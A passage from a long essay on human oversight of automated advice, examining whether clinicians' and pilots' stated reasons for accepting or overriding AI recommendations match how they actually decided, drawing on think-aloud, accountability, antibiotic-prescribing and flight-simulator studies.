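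Their knowledge may have been fairly ordinary. A renter who has always hated traffic noise can say so before she sees any listings, and she will be right about her weights if she acts on that dislike. This knowledge is private, but she can have it without having observed herself choosing. Medical training probably makes doctors' weights more alike than renters', so the fair test for a doctor is whether her stated weights predict her own decisions better than they predict her colleagues' decisions.

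Weights also describe a person's habits over many cases. A doctor may correctly say that she gives kidney function great weight when she prescribes, and still have forgotten to look at it for a patient on Tuesday. If her note for that patient mentions his kidneys, her self-insight makes the note somewhat more credible but can't confirm that she considered them when she made the decision.

### Physicians thinking aloud with an AI system

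Reports that a person gives while making a decision can show how she reached it, including what she thought before and after she noticed a machine's advice. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues recorded such reports from 47 novice physicians, 26 of them medical students without clinical experience, as they decided whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a serious lung disease.

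Each participant diagnosed three patients while thinking aloud. For the first patient they had only a CT scan. For the other two they also had a table of lung measurements and a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system with 90% accuracy. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, one right and one wrong. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis.

Participants were right 77% of the time without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice, 36 had begun with the correct diagnosis but only 24 ended with it, so at least 12 gave up a correct answer. The researchers still estimate that a system that really was right 90% of the time would raise the novices' accuracy to about 87%.

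Jussupow and colleagues sorted the transcripts into five patterns of reasoning.

| Pattern | What the physician did | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Formed a view from the scan and found that the advice agreed, or built the view on the advice | Accepted it if the view came from the advice |
| Belief conformity | Settled a disagreement by general trust in herself or in the system | Accepted it if she trusted the system more |
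| Self-justification | Rechecked only the evidence for her first view | Often rejected it |
| System-justification | Looked for evidence that the system was right, or for a fault that would explain its answer | Accepted it if she looked for support, rejected it if she found a fault |
| Active consideration | Re-examined both her own reasoning and the advice | Usually rejected it |

Physicians accepted wrong advice in three ways, one of which was to build their diagnosis on it from the start. One participant began to speak of the system's diagnosis as her own, corrected herself, and only then examined the scan. She noticed less abnormal tissue than in the previous patient and concluded that this patient had a milder case of COPD, but the patient was healthy.

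Others deferred because they trusted the system more than themselves. One physician had correctly recognised COPD, but when she saw that the system disagreed, she thought that she was no expert in the disease and changed her answer without looking at the scan again. If she had written "not a specialist, deferred to the tool", the note would have been accurate.

The third way is the hardest to detect in a written record. A physician had listed several signs of COPD when he noticed that the system's output was negative for it. He settled on emphysema, a form of lung damage that often accompanies COPD, because it explained the damage he could see and did not contradict the system. If he had written "emphysema on CT" in a note, he would have been citing something he really saw. Only the transcript shows that he turned to emphysema after reading the advice.

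Some physicians rejected wrong advice for mistaken reasons. One decided that a lung-density value had misled the system, and another that the software had displayed the image incorrectly, but both the value and the image were fine. Physicians who explained the advice away like this reported high confidence and were the most satisfied of any group. Their spoken reports may have described their thinking accurately, since a physician who believes the image is faulty has a reason to ignore the machine. But someone who read the written reason "image fault misled software" would probably credit the physician with careful checking, even though the same habit of explaining advice away would have led her to reject correct advice.

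The study is better evidence that these patterns occur than of how common they are. The researchers derived the patterns from a small group, using interviews and questionnaires as well as the transcripts. The design also favoured anyone who went back to the evidence, because only the advice was misleading. Twelve experienced radiologists never based a diagnosis on the advice, but their accuracy still fell from 83% without advice to 67% with wrong advice. They also ignored correct advice more often than the novices did.

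Clinicians seem to treat newer chatbots in a similarly cursory way. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), 12 clinicians thought aloud as they worked through difficult cases with a language model. They mostly used it to look things up, took one detail that confirmed their view, and moved on. They engaged more deeply when the researchers presented the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note.

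### Whether thinking aloud changes the task

Reports given during a decision would be less useful if speaking changed the decision. Ericsson and Simon predict that speaking won't change it when people only voice thoughts they already have, although it may slow them down. In a 1973 experiment by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while learning which features distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 worked in silence. Those who thought aloud took about 50% longer but solved as many problems.

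Having to give reasons can change how people solve a problem. In a 1962 study by Gagné and Smith, people moved disks between pegs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Those who had to state a reason for each move found shorter solutions and later did much better on a harder version. In a follow-up experiment, stating reasons silently produced the same reduction in moves, so the benefit seems to come from having to find a reason.

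Explaining can also change how professionals use evidence. Baranowski had clinical psychologists judge two series of cases and asked some to explain their thinking during the second. Those who explained took two or three times as long. Models of the psychologists' first judgments also predicted their second judgments less well for those who explained than for those who didn't, which suggests that those who explained had changed the weight they gave to different cues.

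Ericsson and Simon's assurance about simple thinking aloud has not always held up. In later experiments, thinking aloud changed how accurately people added numbers and chose between gambles. Retrospective reports in the same experiments showed a good deal of forgetting or fabrication, so waiting until the task is over does not solve the problem. The transcripts of physicians working with AI may therefore show somewhat more deliberation than the same physicians would do silently on a busy ward.

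Override forms ask for an explanation, so their effects should be closer to the effects on the psychologists than to those on Karpf's participants. A doctor who has already decided when the explanation box appears may write something and carry on. But Ericsson and Simon point out that people who expect a question may change how they approach the next task so that they can answer it. A doctor who knows the box is coming could therefore start looking for a reason before she decides.

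## The case for requiring reasons as a check on decisions, and the trials of it

On this third view, a hospital may be right to require written reasons if doing so improves decisions, even if nobody can trust the reasons or ever reads them. A doctor who knows she will have to explain an override may look up the patient's last clotting test before she orders the antibiotic, so that she has something to say. When the box appears, she may still click "Will monitor as recommended" because it is the quickest option. Her entry would be a poor account of her thinking, but the requirement would still have made the patient safer.

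The case for requiring reasons is a claim about what people do, so evidence of confabulation doesn't refute it. Supporting it requires evidence that people decide differently, and better, when they expect to justify themselves. That is far from guaranteed, since that expectation can also make decisions worse.

### When accountability improves judgment

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied accountability since the early 1980s, told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of it do nothing good for judgment. The form that helps is one he calls "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". People have to know before they decide that they will answer to someone they respect, must not know what that person thinks, and must feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock also wrote in a 1999 review that the audience should be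 well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason for asking, and judge people on how they decided rather than on how things turned out.

Tetlock assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can, and each of the two central conditions rules out an easier alternative to self-criticism. Someone who knows what her audience thinks can adopt its view, which Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. Someone who has already committed to a position tends to put her effort into defending it, which he calls defensive bolstering. Only a person who hasn't committed to a position and can't guess what the audience wants has to work out what a critic might object to, and so may find the flaws in her own thinking.

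Some experiments support this. Wilkins's master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), reviews two that Tetlock published in 1983. In one, people who were held accountable gave less weight to the first information they received. In the other, people who expected to justify their position to someone who disagreed either changed it or thought about it in a more complex way. The first result matters for physicians because their early impressions can affect how they interpret later findings.

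People at work often respond less well to accountability. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy, and accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information their own constituencies would find acceptable over the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists studies that link accountability to wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations, and notes that it can amplify biases as well as reduce them.

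A typical override box meets few of Tetlock's conditions. By the time a drug-interaction alert appears, the doctor has placed her order and is somewhat committed to it. She knows the hospital's view from the alert. She may also suspect that nobody will read her reason unless the patient comes to harm, and that reader will care a great deal about the outcome. Tetlock's theory predicts that she will defend the order in terms the reader is likely to accept. "Will monitor as recommended" fits that prediction well. Still, a doctor who has met the box many times knows before she places an order that she may have to give a reason, which is early enough to affect her decision.

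### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something the overseer should remain aware of.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

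Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation can't escape the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the machine produces. Human involvement has to be more than "a token gesture", according to the European data-protection authorities' guidelines. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

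Neither Article 14 nor the guidelines require the overseer to write down a reason for each decision. But an organisation that has to prove its oversight was meaningful will find a file of written reasons convenient. It would then be relying on the reasons as reports of what people thought, which the third view doesn't defend. The employees would also know what the file was for, which is one of the conditions under which Tetlock expects people to write what the audience wants.

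### Accountability and automated aids

Researchers began testing accountability as a remedy for automation bias in the 1990s. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, shows how large the problem could be. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer, keeping a symbol on target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with an average of 0.18 among students without it.

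On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed the aid an average of 3.92 times out of six, although they knew that it could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it gave correct directions about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability would reduce these errors in students doing a simulated flight task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors than students who did not. None of the students wrote reasons; the accountable ones expected to justify themselves to the experimenter after the flight. Wilkins points out that in this line of research the experimenter posed as an authority figure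 and stayed for the session. Students in that position are under much more pressure than people filling in a text box.

Other evidence from automated tasks is mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but accountability eliminated the difference. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported less automation bias among people who felt accountable. This is weaker evidence than a finding based on telling people they are accountable, because conscientious people may both feel accountable and check their instruments. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots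 and found no significant difference in their performance.

In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 people played a game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. No authority figure was present. The people who expected an interview shared more resources, and the two groups' scores also differed. But the interview group did not rate themselves significantly more prepared to justify their decisions. With only 40 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in preparedness, but it illustrates how expecting an interview could change what people do without making them any more prepared to explain it.

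### Typed justifications for antibiotics

*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) provides by far the best evidence that a written reason can change professional decisions. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and influenza, which antibiotics rarely help. The researchers randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive some combination of three interventions, or none, for 18 months.

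One intervention was the "accountable justification". When a clinician tried to prescribe an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, a prompt asked her to type a reason, which then went into the patient's chart. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, a systematic review, describes the prompt used in the pilot. The prompt showed a summary of the guideline for the diagnosis and a notice that other clinicians could see what she typed. If she typed nothing, the chart read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If she cancelled the prescription, she didn't have to type a reason and the chart didn't mention it.

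The other two interventions required no writing. One showed alternative treatments on screen, and the other sent clinicians a monthly email comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers. The table shows the estimated share of visits that ended in an inappropriate antibiotic prescription.

| Intervention | At the start | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 13.1% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% |
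| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% |

Prescribing fell by 11 percentage points even without an intervention. Clinicians in every group had received some education on the guidelines and knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. The rate fell by 18 points with the justification, so the justification itself probably accounted for about 7 of them.

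The pilot shows why such a scheme should be judged against a comparison group. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but none of the interventions, including the justification, was significantly associated with that measure. A hospital that had introduced the prompt for everyone would have credited it with the whole fall. The pilot was much smaller than the later trial, however, so it could have missed a real effect.

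The benefit also depended on the prompt staying in place. ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) summarises a follow-up letter on the year after the interventions ended. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had previously had to write justifications, while it kept falling in the practices that had received no intervention. If writing justifications had changed how these clinicians thought about antibiotics, more of the improvement would probably have lasted, so it seems more likely that they were responding to the prompt.

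### Why the prompt worked

The doctors could have been responding to several things about the box. A doctor might cancel a prescription because the guideline reminds her that this patient has a virus, because another patient is waiting and typing is a nuisance, or because she doesn't want colleagues to read a weak excuse under her name. She has reassessed the patient only in the first case, and the trial can't separate the three. According to its protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the designers wanted to take advantage of "irrational (but predictable)" patterns in human behaviour, and hoped to change what doctors did more than earlier methods had.

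Under Tetlock's theory, conformity is the most likely explanation. The prompt stated the guideline, so doctors had little doubt about what readers of the chart would want to see. Conforming was good for patients because the guideline was right about colds. But a doctor who stops prescribing antibiotics because of what colleagues will think has not shown independent reasoning, even if her decisions improve, since she might have followed a mistaken guideline just as readily.

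The results also don't show that the justifications were true. Meeker and colleagues mainly measured prescriptions, which could fall whether or not the notes were honest. When the requirement changed a decision, it usually left no note, because a doctor who couldn't think of a good reason and cancelled the order had nothing to type. In 1,000 visits at the final rate, about 52 would end in an inappropriate prescription, with either a justification or the default line in the chart. Going by the 7-point difference, the requirement would also have prevented about 70 prescriptions, but none of those would have produced any text, so someone reading the notes would learn almost nothing about whether the requirement worked.

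The requirement could still have changed how accurate the remaining notes were. If the doctors with the weakest reasons cancelled their prescriptions, those who went ahead would have had better reasons on average, and their notes might be more accurate than notes from a ward where everyone overrides. But those who went ahead might instead have been the doctors best at talking themselves into a prescription. A fall in prescribing doesn't show which is true, so someone would have to check the notes against other evidence.

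### Changing the diagnosis to avoid the prompt

A doctor can also avoid the box and still prescribe the antibiotic by recording a different diagnosis, because the prompt for a justification appears only with certain diagnoses. Bronchitis triggers it, but pneumonia does not, because guidelines recommend antibiotics for pneumonia.

This kind of gaming would make the requirement look more effective than it was. Suppose a practice would normally prescribe antibiotics to 23 of 100 patients with bronchitis. With the prompt in place, the doctors still prescribe to all 23 but record 10 of them as having pneumonia. An analyst would then count 13 prescriptions among 90 patients with bronchitis, and the measured rate of inappropriate prescribing would fall from 23% to 14%, though no patient's treatment had changed. Ten patients would also have a pneumonia they never had on their charts. A vague justification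 does less harm, since the next doctor can at least see that it is vague.

Some relabelling may be honest. Bronchitis and early pneumonia can be hard to tell apart, and a doctor who wants to prescribe antibiotics may interpret an uncertain crackle in the chest as a sign of pneumonia. She would be reasoning like the physicians who interpreted a man's worsening chest pain to fit a pulled muscle.

Researchers can check for relabelling by counting antibiotics across all respiratory diagnoses together, since moving a patient from one category to another leaves the total unchanged. In the pilot, this combined rate fell from 38.7% to 24.2%, so relabelling within those categories could explain part of the fall in the pilot, but not all of it. The check would miss patients moved to a diagnosis outside the combined group. A sudden rise in recorded pneumonia would also suggest relabelling.

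### Two trials with language models

Two trials from 2026 tested ways of making physicians more careful with advice from language models. Both changed decisions, but neither tested requiring physicians to give reasons.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six written cases to 72 physicians with training in AI. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but in three cases the researchers had put serious errors into them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also got a nudge, a change to the display that steers people without forcing them. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light based on confidence ratings of the recommendation from three different language models. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher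 on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the registry record reproduced in Syfrah (2026), participants in both groups of this trial listed three possible diagnoses for each case, with the findings for and against each. They wrote these reasons while working through the case, and reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to read them. Both groups had the same writing to do, so it can't explain why one did better.

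The scores also don't show whether the reasons were sincere or accurately described how physicians reached their decisions. A physician earned one point for each correct finding and up to 18 for the final diagnosis, so most of the marks depended on the diagnosis. Reviewers judged whether the findings medically supported it. A physician who accepted ChatGPT's diagnosis at once and then searched the case for supporting findings could have earned full marks whenever ChatGPT was right. Some of the improvement may also have come from trusting the traffic light, which would mean that physicians had switched from relying on one model to relying on the combined output of three. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, one of the three was GPT-5.1, the model that produced the recommendations.

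In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu varied what physicians were told about responsibility. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed 96, after excluding nine who failed attention checks. For each of ten written cases, physicians recorded their own diagnosis, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and rationale, and could revise their answer if the two differed. One group was told nothing about responsibility, a second that the physician was fully responsible, and a third that the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The fourth, "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

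| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The gap is the absolute difference between a physician's average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of correct answers. A physician who gets seven cases out of ten right with an average confidence of 0.75 has a gap of 0.05. On both measures, the dynamic group did significantly better than the group without a statement. The equal group's confidence matched its accuracy significantly less well. Its accuracy was also lower, but that difference could have been due to chance.

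Liu and Wu describe no stage of the trial at which physicians wrote down their reasons. They recorded diagnoses and rated their confidence and their agreement with the AI, but did not have to explain their decisions to anyone. Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is a readiness to explain oneself to somebody. The trial tested statements about responsibility. It suggests that just telling physicians they are fully responsible achieves very little, which should worry hospitals that rely on a signature and a disclaimer.

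The physicians in the dynamic group also revised their diagnoses to follow the AI more often than physicians who received no statement. The equal group did so to a similar extent but had the lowest accuracy of all the groups. The dynamic group was apparently better at choosing when to revise, though Liu and Wu can only suggest why, because they didn't measure how the physicians thought about their responsibility. The study used an online task with 24 physicians in each group, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases a hospital system on it.

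### Asking only those who disagree

When a physician and GPT-5.2 gave the same diagnosis, Liu and Wu's software moved straight to the next case. Doctors likewise don't have to give a reason in an override box when they accept the recommendation. This saves time, but it doesn't catch cases where the doctor and the machine make the same mistake.

Requiring reasons only for overrides also makes agreement the easiest way to avoid writing. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, a working paper on managers, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note that people who anticipate a third party's preferences may decide less well. A doctor may reasonably assume that a hospital which paid for an AI system would like her to follow it. If she has to justify herself only when she overrides it, the requirement could increase the commission errors it was supposed to prevent.

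Whether requiring reasons improves decisions depends on which overrides it discourages. Suppose an AI system is right about 90 patients in 100. Without the requirement, a doctor would rightly override it for 6 of the 10 patients it gets wrong, and wrongly override it for 4 of the 90 it gets right. Eight patients would get the wrong treatment, four because she missed the system's error and four because she overrode correct advice. The hospital then requires a written reason for each override, and her overrides fall from ten to five. If the requirement mostly deters her when her reasons are weak, she might drop all four mistaken overrides and one good one, and only five patients would get the wrong treatment. If it deters her whenever she is busy, she might drop two mistaken overrides and three good ones, and nine patients would get the wrong treatment.

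The hospital would see five overrides either way. In the antibiotic trial, the researchers could count a fall in prescriptions as an improvement because they already knew that those patients rarely needed antibiotics. The hospital can't tell whether a fall in overrides is an improvement unless somebody checks which patients the machine was wrong about.

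## Whether pilots made the checks they reported

In a flight simulator, researchers decide when the machine will be wrong and know what every instrument displayed, so they can compare that with what a pilot says she checked. A 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick gives the clearest example of professionals citing evidence that did not exist.

### A false engine-fire message

The researchers recruited professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic displays replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. These included the engine indication and crew alerting system, which alerts pilots to faults. While the pilots were preparing, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators would also help reveal an engine fire.

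During the flight, the alerting system falsely reported a fire, and nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. But in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Anyone who read only the questionnaires would have concluded that these pilots cross-check their warnings.

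Mosier (2009) reports in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that pilots also remembered several indicators confirming the fire, although none had appeared, and used them to justify the shutdown. She calls this phantom memory.

The false memories are consistent with the questionnaire answers. A pilot who believes that one message is never enough to justify shutting down an engine, and who knows that she shut one down, can reconcile the two only if she saw something besides the message. On Nisbett and Wilson's theory, she would infer what she must have seen and mistake the inference for a memory. The researchers had just told the pilots which signs to expect in a fire, which may have made this easier.

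People who explained their choice of stockings left out a cause that had probably affected them, whereas the pilots added evidence. For someone reading a record, this is a more serious error than leaving out the influence of a warning, because citing a second indicator makes the decision look independently supported.

### Misremembering or misperceiving

The pilots may have shut down the engine because of the message and only later come to remember other signs of fire. If so, the stated reason had no part in the decision, and the pilots were confabulating. Or they may have believed at the time that they saw those signs. They would then have been wrong about the engine, but their stated reason would still explain the decision, since a pilot who thinks she sees two signs of fire has good grounds for shutting the engine down.

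Mosier suggests that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect instead of what is there. But the pilots' recollections after the flight can't show when the error arose. Embarrassment could also have affected their reports, because they had just shut down a healthy engine in front of researchers. Whichever explanation is right, the pilots' reports of confirming signs were not evidence that such signs existed.

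The pilots, however, answered a questionnaire after the flight for a research project, and nobody required them to enter a reason before they could shut down the engine. A doctor filling in an override box usually types within seconds, with the chart still open, so she should be less likely to misremember a result she has just read. But she has more reason to mention a check she never made, because a lawyer might read her entry. The simulator study shows that experienced professionals can report evidence that didn't exist, but not how often they do so in an override box.

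### Pilots who felt accountable

Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. However, pilots who reported feeling responsible for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other indicators and less likely to make errors.

Mosier takes this as a sign that accountability encourages more careful analysis. Careful pilots may instead be more likely to feel accountable, but what pilots reported about themselves here still matched what they did. Their statements about how much evidence a shutdown requires had matched their actions very little.

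### A second pilot

In 2001 Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell published a follow-up with two-person crews, which are normal on airliners. Mosier reports that pilots again remembered indicators of fire that had not been present and used them to justify shutting down the engine. Having a second pilot who could point out the missing indicators evidently doesn't prevent the false memories, though it might make them rarer.

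Skitka tested whether a second person helps by having 48 students fly a simulated task alone and another 96 fly it in pairs. The parallel NASA experiment with professional pilots had used only two-person crews, so it offered no comparison with people working alone. In each student pair, one flew while the other helped to watch for events and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. An automated aid gave six wrong recommendations. Students followed 3.25 of them on average, and pairs did no better than students working alone.

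The experiment also tested three kinds of instruction. Students who were told they could check the aid's recommendations against the gauges and map followed an average of 3.84 wrong ones. Those who were told they must check every recommendation followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. A third group was told to check and was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. That group followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the others, but it missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce.

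Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation, and it made no difference. This is discouraging for hospitals that use an option such as "Physician reviewed drug interaction" to encourage checking. The students didn't have to confirm that they had verified anything, so a box that requires a click might work better. But people could click it without checking, and the record would still show a check.

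### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A pilot who follows a wrong recommendation when a reliable gauge contradicts it may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and given the recommendation more weight. If she then writes "I checked the gauges," the statement is false in the first case but true in the second, where her mistake was in how she weighed the evidence.

Skitka's earlier experiment can't show which of these explanations is correct. Students followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong recommendations, although they knew the gauges were always right. Only one student resisted all six wrong recommendations, and 23.1% followed every one. Most of the students could probably have described a sensible policy for using the aid, even though they had not followed it.

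Some of the students' opinions did match their conduct. Those who thought the aid had given more wrong recommendations tended to follow fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. (Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship, but her figures show this one.) Following wrong recommendations was more strongly associated with feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks, with a correlation of 0.66. This is consistent with students failing to look at the gauges, since people have less reason to watch a gauge if they think the machine is responsible for monitoring it.

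To test the explanations more directly, Skitka gave other students written scenarios that showed them the conflicting evidence. In one, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, in which the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges was 50%, 80% or 90% and the nearest airport was either close or far away.

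Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. Since she had varied the reliability of both sources equally, a general preference for the computer would have produced an average above zero. The average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, the students overwhelmingly followed it. In scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor, the averages were −0.01 and 0.04.

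Skitka concludes that people make commission errors mostly because they don't look. If a computer's recommendation made people discount a gauge, they should have discounted it in the scenarios too. This is a reasonable argument, but the averages conceal a lot. The commonest scores in the aircraft scenario were about 0.33 and −0.33. A student would score 0.33 by following the computer 12 times and the gauges six times:

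(12 − 6) / 18 = 0.33

Some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, so these leanings cancelled out on average. In the reactor scenario, individual scores were spread fairly evenly from one extreme to the other. Some individuals may regularly discount gauges even if people in general don't.

The scenarios also made the evidence unusually easy to weigh, because students saw reliability figures for each source before every choice. A pilot with a fire warning has no such figures. She may take a gauge's disagreement with the computer as a sign that the gauge is broken, which students had little reason to do in the scenarios.

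The students also leaned towards whichever source called for action. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. Students showed the same preference in the car scenario when it was safe to pull over, but not in a dangerous neighbourhood. A fire message also calls for action, so some of the pilots who shut down an engine may have acted more from fear of ignoring a fire than from trust in the computer. If so, a report that they had trusted the warning would have been somewhat misleading.

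Evidence from pilots gives Skitka's conclusion some support. In a 2007 study that Mosier summarises, pilots who met conflicting indicators took longer to reach a diagnosis, consulted more information and double-checked more of it, so they evidently didn't just side with one source. But under time pressure, which a fire warning also creates, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

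### Looking without taking it in

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a task that recorded whether people looked at the readings, so they did not have to ask. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a remote space capsule. When something failed, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. The readings needed to verify it stayed hidden until the student clicked on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then showed its data for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four readings were enough to tell whether the aid was right.

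Manzey and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with this kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it, and people who had never seen the aid fail in training checked least. A minority had opened all the necessary readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues conclude from their second experiment that people can follow wrong advice in three ways. They may check only some of the relevant readings, or see that a reading contradicts the aid and discount it. They may also look at the contradicting reading without taking it in, as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and still pull out. Skitka's scenarios would probably miss this last error, because she questioned the students beforehand to make sure they understood what each source recommended.

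Suppose the aid diagnoses a blocked oxygen valve, but the valve is working and a sensor has failed. An operator opens the flow meter, which shows oxygen flowing normally, then accepts the diagnosis and writes "Checked oxygen flow". The record of her clicks confirms that she opened the meter. But if she didn't take in the reading, she would have accepted the diagnosis whatever the meter had shown. Her statement is true, but a reader can't judge from it whether she reasoned independently.

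Now suppose she noticed the normal flow and decided that the meter must be faulty. She could write the same words, even though she had considered the contradiction and explained it. "Flow normal, suspect meter fault" would be a much more useful note, since someone else could test the meter. Even "Checked oxygen flow, normal" would show that the reading conflicted with the diagnosis. Asking people what a reading was, and not only whether they checked it, makes their answers easier to test. People may still write down the value they expected, but their answers can be compared with the value the system recorded.

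Checks can fail like this in a real cockpit too. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains near Strasbourg on its approach to land. The likely explanation, according to an account quoted by Mosier, is that the pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a mode in which their setting of "−33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent would be only about 800 feet per minute. The cockpit looked much the same in either mode, so a pilot could have glanced at the setting, seen the expected digits and honestly reported checking it, though this doesn't show that anyone on board did.

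Pilots can sometimes feel evidence against a machine's advice without checking an instrument. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. An automated aid helped when it was right, but when it was wrong, pilots did worse than they did with no aid, mainly because they followed it despite contrary cues they could feel in the aircraft's movement. The effect was stronger when the aid recommended a response as well as identifying where the ice was. The pilots may have felt the cues and discounted them, or been so absorbed in the recommendation that they barely registered them, and neither error is a failure to check an instrument.

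*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental research, finds that experts as well as novices monitor automation too little, particularly when manual tasks compete for their attention. Practice alone does not solve the problem. An experienced pilot's statement that she checked may be more credible than a student's for other reasons, but her experience doesn't guarantee that the check had any effect.

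### Evidence from real flights

There is very little evidence from real flights. Mosier cites her 2004 analysis with Jacobson of pilots' incident reports. Pilots tended to describe reacting quickly to a familiar pattern when they had traffic problems in good visibility. When they had equipment problems, they more often described checking and cross-checking indicators before reaching a diagnosis.

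Those accounts are plausible, and an equipment fault usually leaves more to check than an aircraft in plain view. But the analysis covers what pilots mentioned, and a pilot's report alone can't confirm that she made the checks. Competent pilots also know they should cross-check when equipment fails. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine remembered confirming evidence in this kind of situation, so the number of reports that mention cross-checking is a doubtful measure of how often pilots did it. Incident reports are also selective, because a pilot who never noticed a problem has nothing to report.

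A stronger field test would compare each pilot's account with a recording of the same event. Collision-avoidance systems suit this test because they can issue an instruction to climb or descend at a particular moment. Flight data can show whether the aircraft did so, how quickly and how steeply. If a pilot reported climbing at once but the recording showed a ten-second delay or a descent, her report would be wrong about what she did.

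Recordings would be less help in checking a pilot's reasons. Suppose a pilot ignores a command to climb and reports that she had the other aircraft in sight and judged it safe to stay level. Radar could show where the other aircraft was, weather records could show whether she could probably have seen it, and the flight recorder could confirm that she stayed level. None of these would show that she saw the aircraft before she decided, or that she would have climbed if she hadn't seen it.

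## Whether clinicians know how much the advice moved them

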